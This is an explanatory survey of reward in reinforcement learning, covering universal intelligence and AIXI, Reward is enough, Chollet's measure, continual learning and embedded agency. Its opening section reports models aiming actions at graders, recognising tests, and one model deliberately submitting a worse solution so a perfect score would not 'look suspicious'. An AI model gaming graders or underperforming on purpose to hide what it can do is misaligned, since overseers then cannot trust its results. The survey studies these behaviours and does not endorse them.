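The evidence on o3 also comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. But a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader on three of four tasks.

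### What behaviour and stated reasoning reveal about motive

A model that takes control of its reward may not value reward. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI might seize the button that delivers its reward to prevent training from changing its values. It would appear to be seeking the reward signal, but its aim would be to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

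A model's written reasoning may not settle the question, because a statement such as "to get a higher reward, I should do this" has several possible meanings. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a way of talking that it learned from texts about AI. Or it may be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Reasoning that does not mention the grader is also weak evidence that a model is not seeking reward. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without such reasoning.

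Models can also recognise the tests. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the user's preference because it thought graders would reward this. Its answer counted as evidence against reward-seeking, but its reasoning showed that it was seeking reward. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Mythos Preview had deliberately submitted a worse solution after gaining access to the correct answers, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

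Measurements inside the network avoid some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had been helping it to earn reward. The result doesn't show whether the model valued the reward or used its knowledge of the grader to work out what the task required.

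## Is maximising reward across many environments the same as general intelligence?

An observer can measure how much reward a trained system earns, whatever the system is pursuing. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed defining a system's intelligence as the weighted sum of the rewards it earns across every environment that a computer could simulate.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, started with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Most of these describe coping with circumstances a person could not fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or an arbitrary machine, so their framework uses rewards to communicate the goal in each environment.

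### Adding up reward over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This cap replaces a discount, because any fixed discount limits how far ahead it is useful to plan, and whatever the limit, some task requires planning further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

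K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8 and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, so success in the simpler one counts 128 times as much. Complex environments can still matter collectively, because there are so many of them.

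The weights express *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. An agent that generalises in the simpler way will do better in most of the heavily weighted environments.

A more intelligent agent won't do better in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player gets $10 for each "yes", until the thirteenth round, when the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A player who has noticed the pattern dies, while one who hasn't may survive by luck. Their measure of intelligence therefore gives higher scores to agents whose choices work well on average, given what the agent could have known.

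The chess computer Deep Blue has a low Υ because it plays one fairly complex game superbly and can do nothing else. A simple program that records which action brought the best reward after each observation would score higher. An agent can also score higher by looking further ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. All rewards halve at each step. If sliding at the first step would earn 1, resting twice earns 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.09, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.5. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, so it will earn less than one that looks two steps ahead and climbs.

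Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so a person might do poorly in the strange environments that make up most of the sum.

### The agent with the highest score

The policy that maximises Υ is called AIXI, which Hutter defined before the measure existed. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by discarding programs that conflict with what has happened. It then calculates the expected future reward of every possible course of action under the remaining programs, and takes the first step of the best course.

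Suppose only two programs are left, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1.

| Program | Probability | Reward for going left | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 0.4 | 0.2 |

AIXI goes left. If it receives nothing, it discards the shorter program and goes right from then on.

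No computer can run AIXI. Computing K means finding the length of the shortest program for an output, which requires knowing whether each shorter program will eventually produce the same output or run for ever, and no general method can determine that. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Even if K were computable, considering every possible future would take far too long.

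The measure itself has the same problem, so Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it. A tester could generate environments from random programs and replace K with a computable complexity measure that also counts running time.

AIXI is also not the best agent for any particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no particular knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving software would do better on Earth and worse almost everywhere else.

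### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter choose a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs all the programs. Any universal computer can imitate any other by using a translator program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a translator. But even a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

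A bad choice of machine causes a system that only predicts to make only a limited number of extra errors, because the system sees the correct next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent that has to act, however, may never learn the results of actions it doesn't try.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use this difference to construct reference machines on which AIXI behaves absurdly. They take any policy a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, and call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

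As long as the agent does nothing, the trap and the normal environments produce the same observations, so the agent gets no evidence against the trap. Let the small number ε set the weight of the other environments. With ε = 0.01, the trap keeps a probability of about 0.99. If the best possible value is 1, any action other than doing nothing is worth at most 0.0099, even if it would achieve the best value in every normal environment. AIXI will do nothing as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing nothing.

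The same construction can make AIXI worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a series of random-looking bits, and the dogmatic policy gets only every third bit right. It earns an average reward of 1/3 per bit, so AIXI keeps following it, although guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2.

Leike and Hutter show that, whichever machine is used to calculate Υ, an AIXI built on some other machine scores close to the minimum. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, also scores very close to the maximum if Υ is calculated with the right machine. Hutter had earlier shown that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this result doesn't distinguish AIXI, because the same is true of every policy. For any policy, one can construct an environment that rewards its choices and punishes the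 alternatives.

### Can a better machine or more exploration help?

The obvious objection is that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already noted that the choice of machine can change which of two agents scores higher, and they suggested using only simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the scores of very capable agents.

"Not rigged" is hard to turn into a rule. Requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary one would not exclude every dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, an ordinary program needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. The translator in the other direction has to include the dogmatic policy, so it is long if the policy is complicated but very short if the policy is "do nothing". As Leike and Hutter point out, someone also still has to choose the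 ordinary machine. One attempt to find the most natural machine mathematically, by comparing how easily machines simulate one another, ended with a proof that the method has no solution.

Another option is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does, as an algorithm called BayesExp does. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, whichever reference machine it uses. But it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be disastrous. It can also satisfy the guarantee by falling into a pit where every action earns the same low reward, because any action it takes there is optimal.

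The difficulty is therefore worst where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter note that an agent's performance approaches the optimum despite a bad prior if the agent can get from any state to any other and its planning horizon keeps growing.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares two agents without weighting environments. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and a voting system combines the votes. If the number of environments is finite, Arrow's theorem implies that any such system meeting two mild conditions lets one environment decide every comparison. If it is infinite, some systems meet the conditions without giving one environment that power, but nobody can write down a concrete example. The result also depends on which voting system is chosen, much as a weighted measure depends on the machine chosen to set the weights.

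I think the dogmatic machines don't settle how AIXI behaves on an ordinary machine, but they refute Legg and Hutter's claim that the measure is free of subjective criteria.

 

The weights work much like the distribution of practice goals that a designer has to choose for a zero-shot agent.

### One rich environment instead of many

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that a single environment can produce general intelligence if it is complex enough. Their *reward-is-enough hypothesis* is that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. This hypothesis concerns what an agent needs to pursue a goal, whereas the reward hypothesis concerns whether a reward can express every goal.

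The paper's first example is a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The reward depends only on hunger, but earning it takes perception, motor control, planning, memory and social skill.

The reward can be even simpler, such as 1 for every round pebble an agent collects. The agent would need to recognise pebbles and find beaches. It could collect more by understanding tides, using vehicles and persuading people to help, and might eventually found a company. Silver and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may not matter much, because in a world like ours many different rewards require the same abilities.

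"Reward is enough" proposes that general intelligence could come from maximising a single reward in one complex environment. An animal encounters food, rivals, injuries and droughts in one continuous life, so it must achieve many smaller goals to maximise a single reward. On this view, Legg and Hutter's range of environments becomes a range of situations within one environment.

Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in such an environment would acquire these abilities in practice. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, whose reward in Go is 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, local tactics and how to balance territory against influence, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can easily play millions of games, so AlphaZero's success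 is weaker evidence about learning in the natural world.

Alexander proves that in any environment without chance, an agent that ignores all its observations can match any other agent's score by repeating that agent's moves from a list. For example, a robot with a list of 15 moves can reach its dock in one fixed maze with its camera off. Silver and colleagues can reply that somebody must first find the list, that chance events would make it fail, and that no real agent could store a list long enough for a whole life. An environment may therefore force a learner to become intelligent even though a high score there does not prove that a system is intelligent.

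### Is the hypothesis empty?

Critics including Herbert Roitblat have argued that the hypothesis is empty. Any behaviour maximises some reward, as the example of the twitching robot showed, so saying that intelligent behaviour does seems uninformative.

Silver and colleagues accept the premise but make a stronger claim. They argue that language would arise even from rewards unrelated to language, such as a reward for collecting pebbles. A designer could also produce grammatical sentences by rewarding them directly, but that would not support the hypothesis. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if agents in complex worlds earned nearly all the available reward without developing memory or social skill.

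A defender could then say that the world was not rich enough. "Rich" therefore needs an independent definition, because if it means "such that maximising reward requires intelligence", the hypothesis is true by definition. A rich environment has to be complex in ways that affect the reward. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so the best policy there requires no ability.

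The argument is also about the policy that maximises reward, which trained agents rarely reach. Founding a pebble company may collect more pebbles than walking along a beach, but an agent that already does well on the beach would have to collect fewer pebbles for a long time before the company made up the loss. Learning can stop at a policy that needs far fewer abilities than the best one, as with the robot that learned to steer left.

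### The kitchen robot and other objections

Silver and colleagues also give the example of a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. They argue that it must learn to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family, which would keep the kitchen clean for ever. To prevent this, people have to supply constraints and revise them whenever a new pet or toddler arrives.

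This objection is persuasive about safety but weaker against the hypothesis, because a robot that could defeat a whole family would need considerable intelligence. It does show that a reward need not produce the abilities its designer has in mind, since a robot that removes the children does not need to be able to encourage them. Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote that a person might judge cleanliness by occasional inspection. An inspector could give an empty house a low score, but then, as Glukhov maintains, human judgement is supplying part of what the reward leaves out.

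Glukhov also argues that a robot cannot learn by trial and error what is forbidden, because some errors are unacceptable even once. Silver and colleagues allow for built-in knowledge, such as that of a newborn gazelle, which has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Evolution gave the gazelle this knowledge, and a designer could give a robot something similar. With this allowance, one can still claim that such knowledge serves reward, but not that the individual agent could learn all of it from reward.

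Glukhov's evidence about people is that a typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and that many criminals would earn more over a lifetime from legal work. A defender can answer that people also value achievement, status or excitement. Glukhov anticipates this and replies that once the reward includes so much, nobody can identify what people maximise or how they would know they were maximising it. This is a fair criticism of reward as an explanation of particular human choices, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent with a definite reward would fail to develop intelligence.

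In Glukhov's example of simulated markets, traders with almost no intelligence can produce realistic market behaviour, because that behaviour comes mostly from the market's rules. Complex results therefore do not by themselves show that the agents behind them have complex abilities.

### Enough in principle and enough at feasible cost

A reward can define the right behaviour without helping an agent find it. Suppose a lock has a 20-digit code, and the agent gets 1 for entering the right code and 0 for any other. The reward identifies the best policy, but there are 10²⁰ codes, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

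Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They point out that an agent can learn from more than its reward. It can predict its observations, build a model of the world and watch other agents, all to earn more reward later.

This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what "enough" means, because reward remains the only objective while most of the information may come from elsewhere. Amazon's language model, for example, learned to write from text and supervised examples before receiving any reward. Silver and colleagues doubt that human data alone could be enough, because recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Their argument supports adding interaction and reward to learning from data, but it does not show that learning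 from reward alone would be practical.

### Chollet's alternative

A measure of intelligence could include how much built-in knowledge and practice a system needs to learn a skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He treats skill itself as the product of intelligence, because a designer can give a system almost any skill by building in the necessary knowledge or providing enough practice.

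His full formula averages over a chosen range of tasks and over possible courses of training. It also lets the tester say how valuable each skill is. For one task and one course of training, the central part is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

All three quantities are shares of the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *Priors* are the share that the system's initial knowledge supplies. *Experience* is the relevant information the system receives in training that it did not already know. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that the shortest program for handling the training situations does not explain.

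Suppose robots have to learn to deliver parcels in unfamiliar buildings, and the shortest adequate program is 100 bits long. The shortest program for the training buildings accounts for 40 of those bits, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Two robots each start with 20 bits of relevant knowledge, and a demonstration contains another 20. The quick robot learns those 20 bits the first time it sees the demonstration. The slow robot retains nothing until the fourth time, so it receives the same 20 bits four times. A third robot also needs only one demonstration, but it starts with 80 relevant bits.

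| Robot | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Quick, with more built in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

All three robots end up delivering parcels equally well. The slow robot made up for inefficient learning with more practice, and the third robot had much less to learn.

Like Υ, Chollet's measure uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly and it depends on a reference machine. The tester must also choose the range of tasks. Chollet makes that choice openly and favours the kinds of tasks people face, whereas Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid any human standard.

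Results on the ARC puzzles illustrate the difference between skill and efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pre-training. It trains from scratch on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes, and solves 20 per cent of an evaluation set from the first version of the test. A large language model could score far higher and still be a less efficient learner, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of data.

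Extra computation can also raise the score. On the second version of the test, software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers raised its score from 31 to 54 per cent and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet's formula has terms for knowledge and practice but not for computation.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that AI systems still reasoned well only on subjects their training data covered. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen since, but they don't measure how much relevant knowledge a model started with.

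### Does total reward already count efficiency?

Legg and Hutter point out that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data. An agent usually earns less reward while it is still learning, so a slow learner has a lower total. Suppose two agents earn 0 per attempt until they master a task and 1 afterwards, and one needs 10 attempts to master it while the other needs 60. Over 100 attempts they earn 90 and 40, but over 10,000 attempts their totals are nearly equal, at 9,990 and 9,940. Total reward therefore penalises slow learning heavily only when the agent has few attempts or early rewards count for more.

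A designer can strengthen the penalty for slow learning by making efficiency part of the objective. ARC-AGI-3 does this by scoring the number of moves, and a reward function could also deduct points for every practice attempt. Describing an agent as a reward maximiser can then account for slow learning.

Built-in knowledge is harder to account for, because the agent has it before it receives any reward. Leike and Hutter show that a computer could come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing a table of AIXI's moves up to the point where later rewards hardly count. Such a system learns nothing, and it would score poorly on Chollet's measure because nearly all its skill comes from its priors. Legg and Hutter are content to call it intelligent, since they care only about how well a system works.

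They also reject computational efficiency as part of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. That seems right for measuring what a system can do now. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting what the system could learn to do when its stored knowledge no longer applies.

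### What competence at many goals requires

An agent that performs well on many goals must at least know a good deal about its environment. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025. They showed that if an agent is competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals, an observer can recover a model of its environment from its choices.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The goals include long sequences of steps and choices between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible.

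The proof works by giving the agent revealing choices. Suppose a robot gets through a sticky door on 70 per cent of its attempts, and an observer wants to find this number from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives it the following goal, where k is a number the observer can vary:

- either turn left first, then get through the door at most k times in 100 attempts
- or turn right first, then get through it more than k times in 100 attempts

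A competent robot turns right if k is 50, because it will probably get through more than 50 times, and left if k is 90. A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 70, so an observer can infer that the probability of getting through is 0.7. A robot that achieves only half the best possible probability of success must still turn right when k is 67 or less and left when k is 72 or more, so the observer's estimate is off by about 0.02. Longer goals make the estimate more accurate. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of how the environment responds.

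An agent competent only at immediate goals does not have to contain such a model. To choose the door more likely to open on the next attempt, it only has to know which door is better. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.7 and 0.1.

Even if a general agent is trained without an explicit model of its environment, its policy contains the same information as such a model, provided the agent meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem does not show that the agent plans with this information, or that a researcher would find it in one identifiable part of the network. An enormous table of the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. The proof also does not show that reward-based training will produce an agent this competent.

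The theorem also covers many goals in one unchanging environment. A robot that meets the theorem's conditions in one house may have learned nothing about the house next door, so it could still have a low Υ and learn slowly by Chollet's measure.

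## What if the agent keeps learning, is part of its world, or sets its own goals?

Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) consider this a weakness in a field that sets out to explain intelligent agents. Q-learning is only one way to build an agent, whereas a Markov decision process describes a whole family of problems. Abel and colleagues argue that without a general model of agents, researchers struggle to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents, or to say where an agent ends and its environment begins.

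They also object to treating learning as the search for a solution, as when an agent plays Go until it has mastered the game and can then stop learning. The third habit they object to is taking the reward hypothesis for granted, although it holds only for goals that satisfy the five axioms. They would drop the first two habits entirely and keep rewards as one of several ways to express goals.

The maze robot fits all the usual assumptions. Its training ended, its control program ran outside the maze, and a designer chose the dock as its goal. A household robot might have to keep learning for years, its computer would be part of the house it has to understand, and it might have to decide for itself what to work on.

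### Agents that never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a problem continual if its best agents never stop learning. Its definition of stopping depends on the choice of a *basis*, a set of policies such as all those that one network can represent with different parameters. We can describe any agent as switching between members of some basis as its history grows. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single member. A continual learning agent never does this, whatever happens to it.

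In their main example, an agent moves around a grid that has ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. At each step, the layout has a 0.001 probability of changing without warning, so it lasts 1,000 steps on average. They compared a Q-learner with a constant step size of 0.1 to one whose step size shrank towards zero. The learner with the constant step size earned more reward, averaged over 250 runs.

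For example, suppose a robot has turned left 1,000 times and received a reward of 1 each time, and then the reward for turning left drops to 0. If the robot gives all its experience equal weight, its estimate is still 0.91 after another 100 tries. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below 0.1 after 22 tries. In a house that never changed, the constant step size would make the estimate less accurate, because random variation in the rewards would keep moving it.

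Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis, the set of policies it is described as switching between. Suppose a robot sweeps the kitchen on odd days and the study on even days. If the basis contains only "always the kitchen" and "always the study", the robot never stops switching, so it counts as a continual learner. It no longer counts if the basis also includes "alternate between them", because it has then followed a single policy throughout. Abel, Precup and colleagues accept this but reply that designers rarely have a free choice of basis, because the size of the network they can use largely determines it.

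*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the criticism further by proposing to replace the Markov decision process with a formalism based on histories, and to evaluate agents by a new form of regret designed for continual learning.

### A world bigger than the agent

An agent may have to keep learning even if its world never changes. Suppose a house has ten rooms and a robot has enough memory to map only one at a time. It earns a reward of 1 per step in a room it has mapped and 0.5 elsewhere, and it spends 100 steps in each room before moving on. If it maps one room and then stops learning, it averages 0.55 per step. If it spends its first 10 steps in each room replacing the old map with a new one, it averages 0.95.

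Khurram Javed and Sutton generalised this idea in 2024 as the *big world hypothesis*. It says that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Javed and Sutton argue that bigger computers won't close the gap, because the world grows more complex as computing power grows. For example, a robot with a better computer will also have to deal with other machines that have better computers.

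*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues, also from 2024. On that view, as larger models take on more tasks, fewer functions can solve them all, so the models should converge on a shared picture of reality. If that picture became good enough, an agent could train in a simulator and then act in the real world without further learning.

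The two views conflict less than they seem to. A model could learn everything that is generally true of houses and still not know where a particular family left its keys this morning. The big world argument is strongest for such details, because there are too many to store in advance and they soon go out of date.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent can keep learning only if its network can. Dohare and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks can do this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of the 1,000 categories of photographs in ImageNet. With ordinary training, the network got 89 per cent of test pictures right on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network.

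This decline was a loss of *plasticity*, the ability to learn something new. It was different from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge, because the researchers tested the network only on its current pair of categories. Dohare and colleagues found a similar decline in a simulated four-legged robot that learned from reward while the floor's friction kept changing.

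One cause is that parts of the network stop responding. A common kind of unit, the *ReLU*, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit's input is x − 2 and x never exceeds 1. The unit then outputs 0 for every picture, and a small change to its weights doesn't change the loss. The slopes are therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights as they are and the unit keeps outputting 0. A new network has few such units, but they can accumulate over thousands of tasks.

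Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones. Networks trained this way did not decline as the others did. But the networks were small by current standards and learned from scratch, so the experiments don't show how quickly a large language model would lose plasticity.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, connect this problem to the big world argument. They imagine an environment that is itself a computation and that runs the agent as one of its parts. However large the agent is, its environment is larger. They then give the agent a goal called *interactivity*:

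interactivity = K(future) − K(future given the past)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the future and past are sequences of the agent's observations and actions. If describing a robot's next actions takes 100 bits without its past and 20 bits given its past, its interactivity is 80 bits. A robot that always turns left scores close to 0 because its future is simple to describe. A robot that chooses by coin toss also scores close to 0, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

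Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing an approximate version of this goal is suboptimal if it stops learning. The result depends heavily on the goal, because the approximate version measures how much better the agent predicts its future by continuing to learn than by staying as it is. An agent that has stopped learning therefore scores 0 by definition. But a robot whose only goal is to reach its dock in a house it knows perfectly loses nothing if it stops learning. The theorem provides a useful test problem, but it doesn't show that ordinary rewards require endless learning.

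In their experiment, the agent observed nothing except its own actions. A deep network of ReLUs soon failed to produce any predictable pattern. A deep linear network, which has no cut-off at zero, produced slowly changing waves that a continually updated predictor could follow, and adding layers raised its score considerably. This fits the view that the usual deep networks are poorly suited to endless learning. But deep linear networks aren't a practical remedy, because they can represent only linear functions, no matter how many layers they have.

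### Sutton's OaK

Sutton believes that agents should build their knowledge while they run. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, he argued that the world is too big for designers to supply the necessary abstractions in advance. He proposes an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a skill that lasts many steps, such as going to the kitchen, and consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop.

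NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of another of his talks, lists five steps that the agent carries out continually. A household robot might go through them like this:

1. It constructs a feature of its situation, such as being beside the sofa.
2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that does so from anywhere in the house.
4. It learns a model of the option, for example that it takes about 12 steps and works nine times out of ten.
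5. It plans with this model, treating the whole trip to the sofa as a single move.

Trips to the sofa can then become part of larger skills, such as tidying the living room. All the components keep learning, and the agent also learns to adjust a separate step size for each weight.

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left the research firm Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's aim as learning from experience instead of large data sets. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". The company hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

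OaK is still a plan. *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), a Chinese news report on a talk that same month, says Sutton acknowledged that he can't build it yet and that general AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that he considers the main problem with today's systems to be that they can't learn continually, which covers both forgetting and the loss of plasticity. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The ImageNet experiment is weak evidence for that claim, because it did not test whether networks remembered earlier pairs.

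### Endless learning as reward maximisation

Sutton's OaK agent still learns from actions, observations and rewards, and he sees its subtasks as a way to get better at earning reward.

An agent that never stops learning can still maximise its reward over a lifetime. Abel, Precup and colleagues treat an agent and its policy as the same thing, so "keep updating Q with a step size of 0.1, and usually take the action with the highest Q" counts as a policy. That policy stays fixed while the agent's behaviour keeps changing. They also assume that a reward captures the agent's goal, and define the best agents as those that perform best by that reward.

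This defence works, but it restricts the claim that the best agents never stop learning to agents with limited resources. An agent with unlimited memory could play the ten-layout grid with one fixed policy that works out the current layout from everything the agent has seen. A small network can't represent that policy with a single setting of its parameters, so it has to keep changing them. To describe agents with limited resources as optimisers, one has to maximise over the agents that somebody could build, instead of over all policies.

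An agent can also learn without changing its parameters. DeepMind's AdA improved over several attempts at a new task with its parameters fixed, and a language model can write notes and read them later. Whether such a model has stopped learning again depends on the basis. It has stopped if the basis is the set of parameter settings, but not if the basis is the set of simple policies that its notes lead it to follow.

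GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that better memory can greatly improve an agent's performance without any change to its network. But those games are short. A robot's notes from ten years of work would exceed any context a network can process at once, so the robot would have to decide what to keep. Notes may also be a poor way to learn some skills. A written description of how to balance a tray doesn't replace practice that adjusts the movements themselves.

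### An agent inside its world

AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations, but no computer can run AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers contains a working AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI *dualistic*. A dualistic agent is like someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller, sees it only on the screen, and never has to think about being part of it.

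A smaller agent that a computer could run has the same difficulty. Suppose a robot has n bits of memory and the rest of the house takes m bits to describe. A complete description of the house with the robot in it takes n + m bits, which is more than the robot has. The exact contents of its own memory would alone fill all n bits. A program can contain its own source code, because the code may be much shorter than the memory it uses, but an embedded agent has to leave out most of the detail about its world and itself.

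This undermines the usual guarantees for learning by Bayes' rule, which assume that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but a robot considers only the hypotheses that the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds never settle. At some times the robot will be almost certain that the coin favours heads, and at other times almost certain that it favours tails.

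One guarantee still holds. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/8, the robot's total prediction loss can exceed that hypothesis's total loss by at most log 8, or about 2.08 nats. But this limits only prediction errors. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known guarantees about AIXI's actions still assume that the true world is among its hypotheses.

Because an embedded agent is made of ordinary parts, it can modify itself or build a more capable successor. It then needs some assurance that the result will keep its goals. A search it runs may also produce another optimiser with a different objective, much as training may produce a learned optimiser.

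### Five dollars or ten

The best action is also harder to define for an agent that can reason about its own program. In Demski and Garrabrant's main example, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

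Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself.

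*Löb's theorem* states that if a system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, it can prove P. So a proof of P exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't help by itself. To calculate what would follow from taking the $10, the agent divides by the probability that it will do so. If it is certain that it won't, it has to divide 0 by 0, which is undefined. Having the agent occasionally act at random solves this in many cases, because it then learns from experience what each choice leads to.

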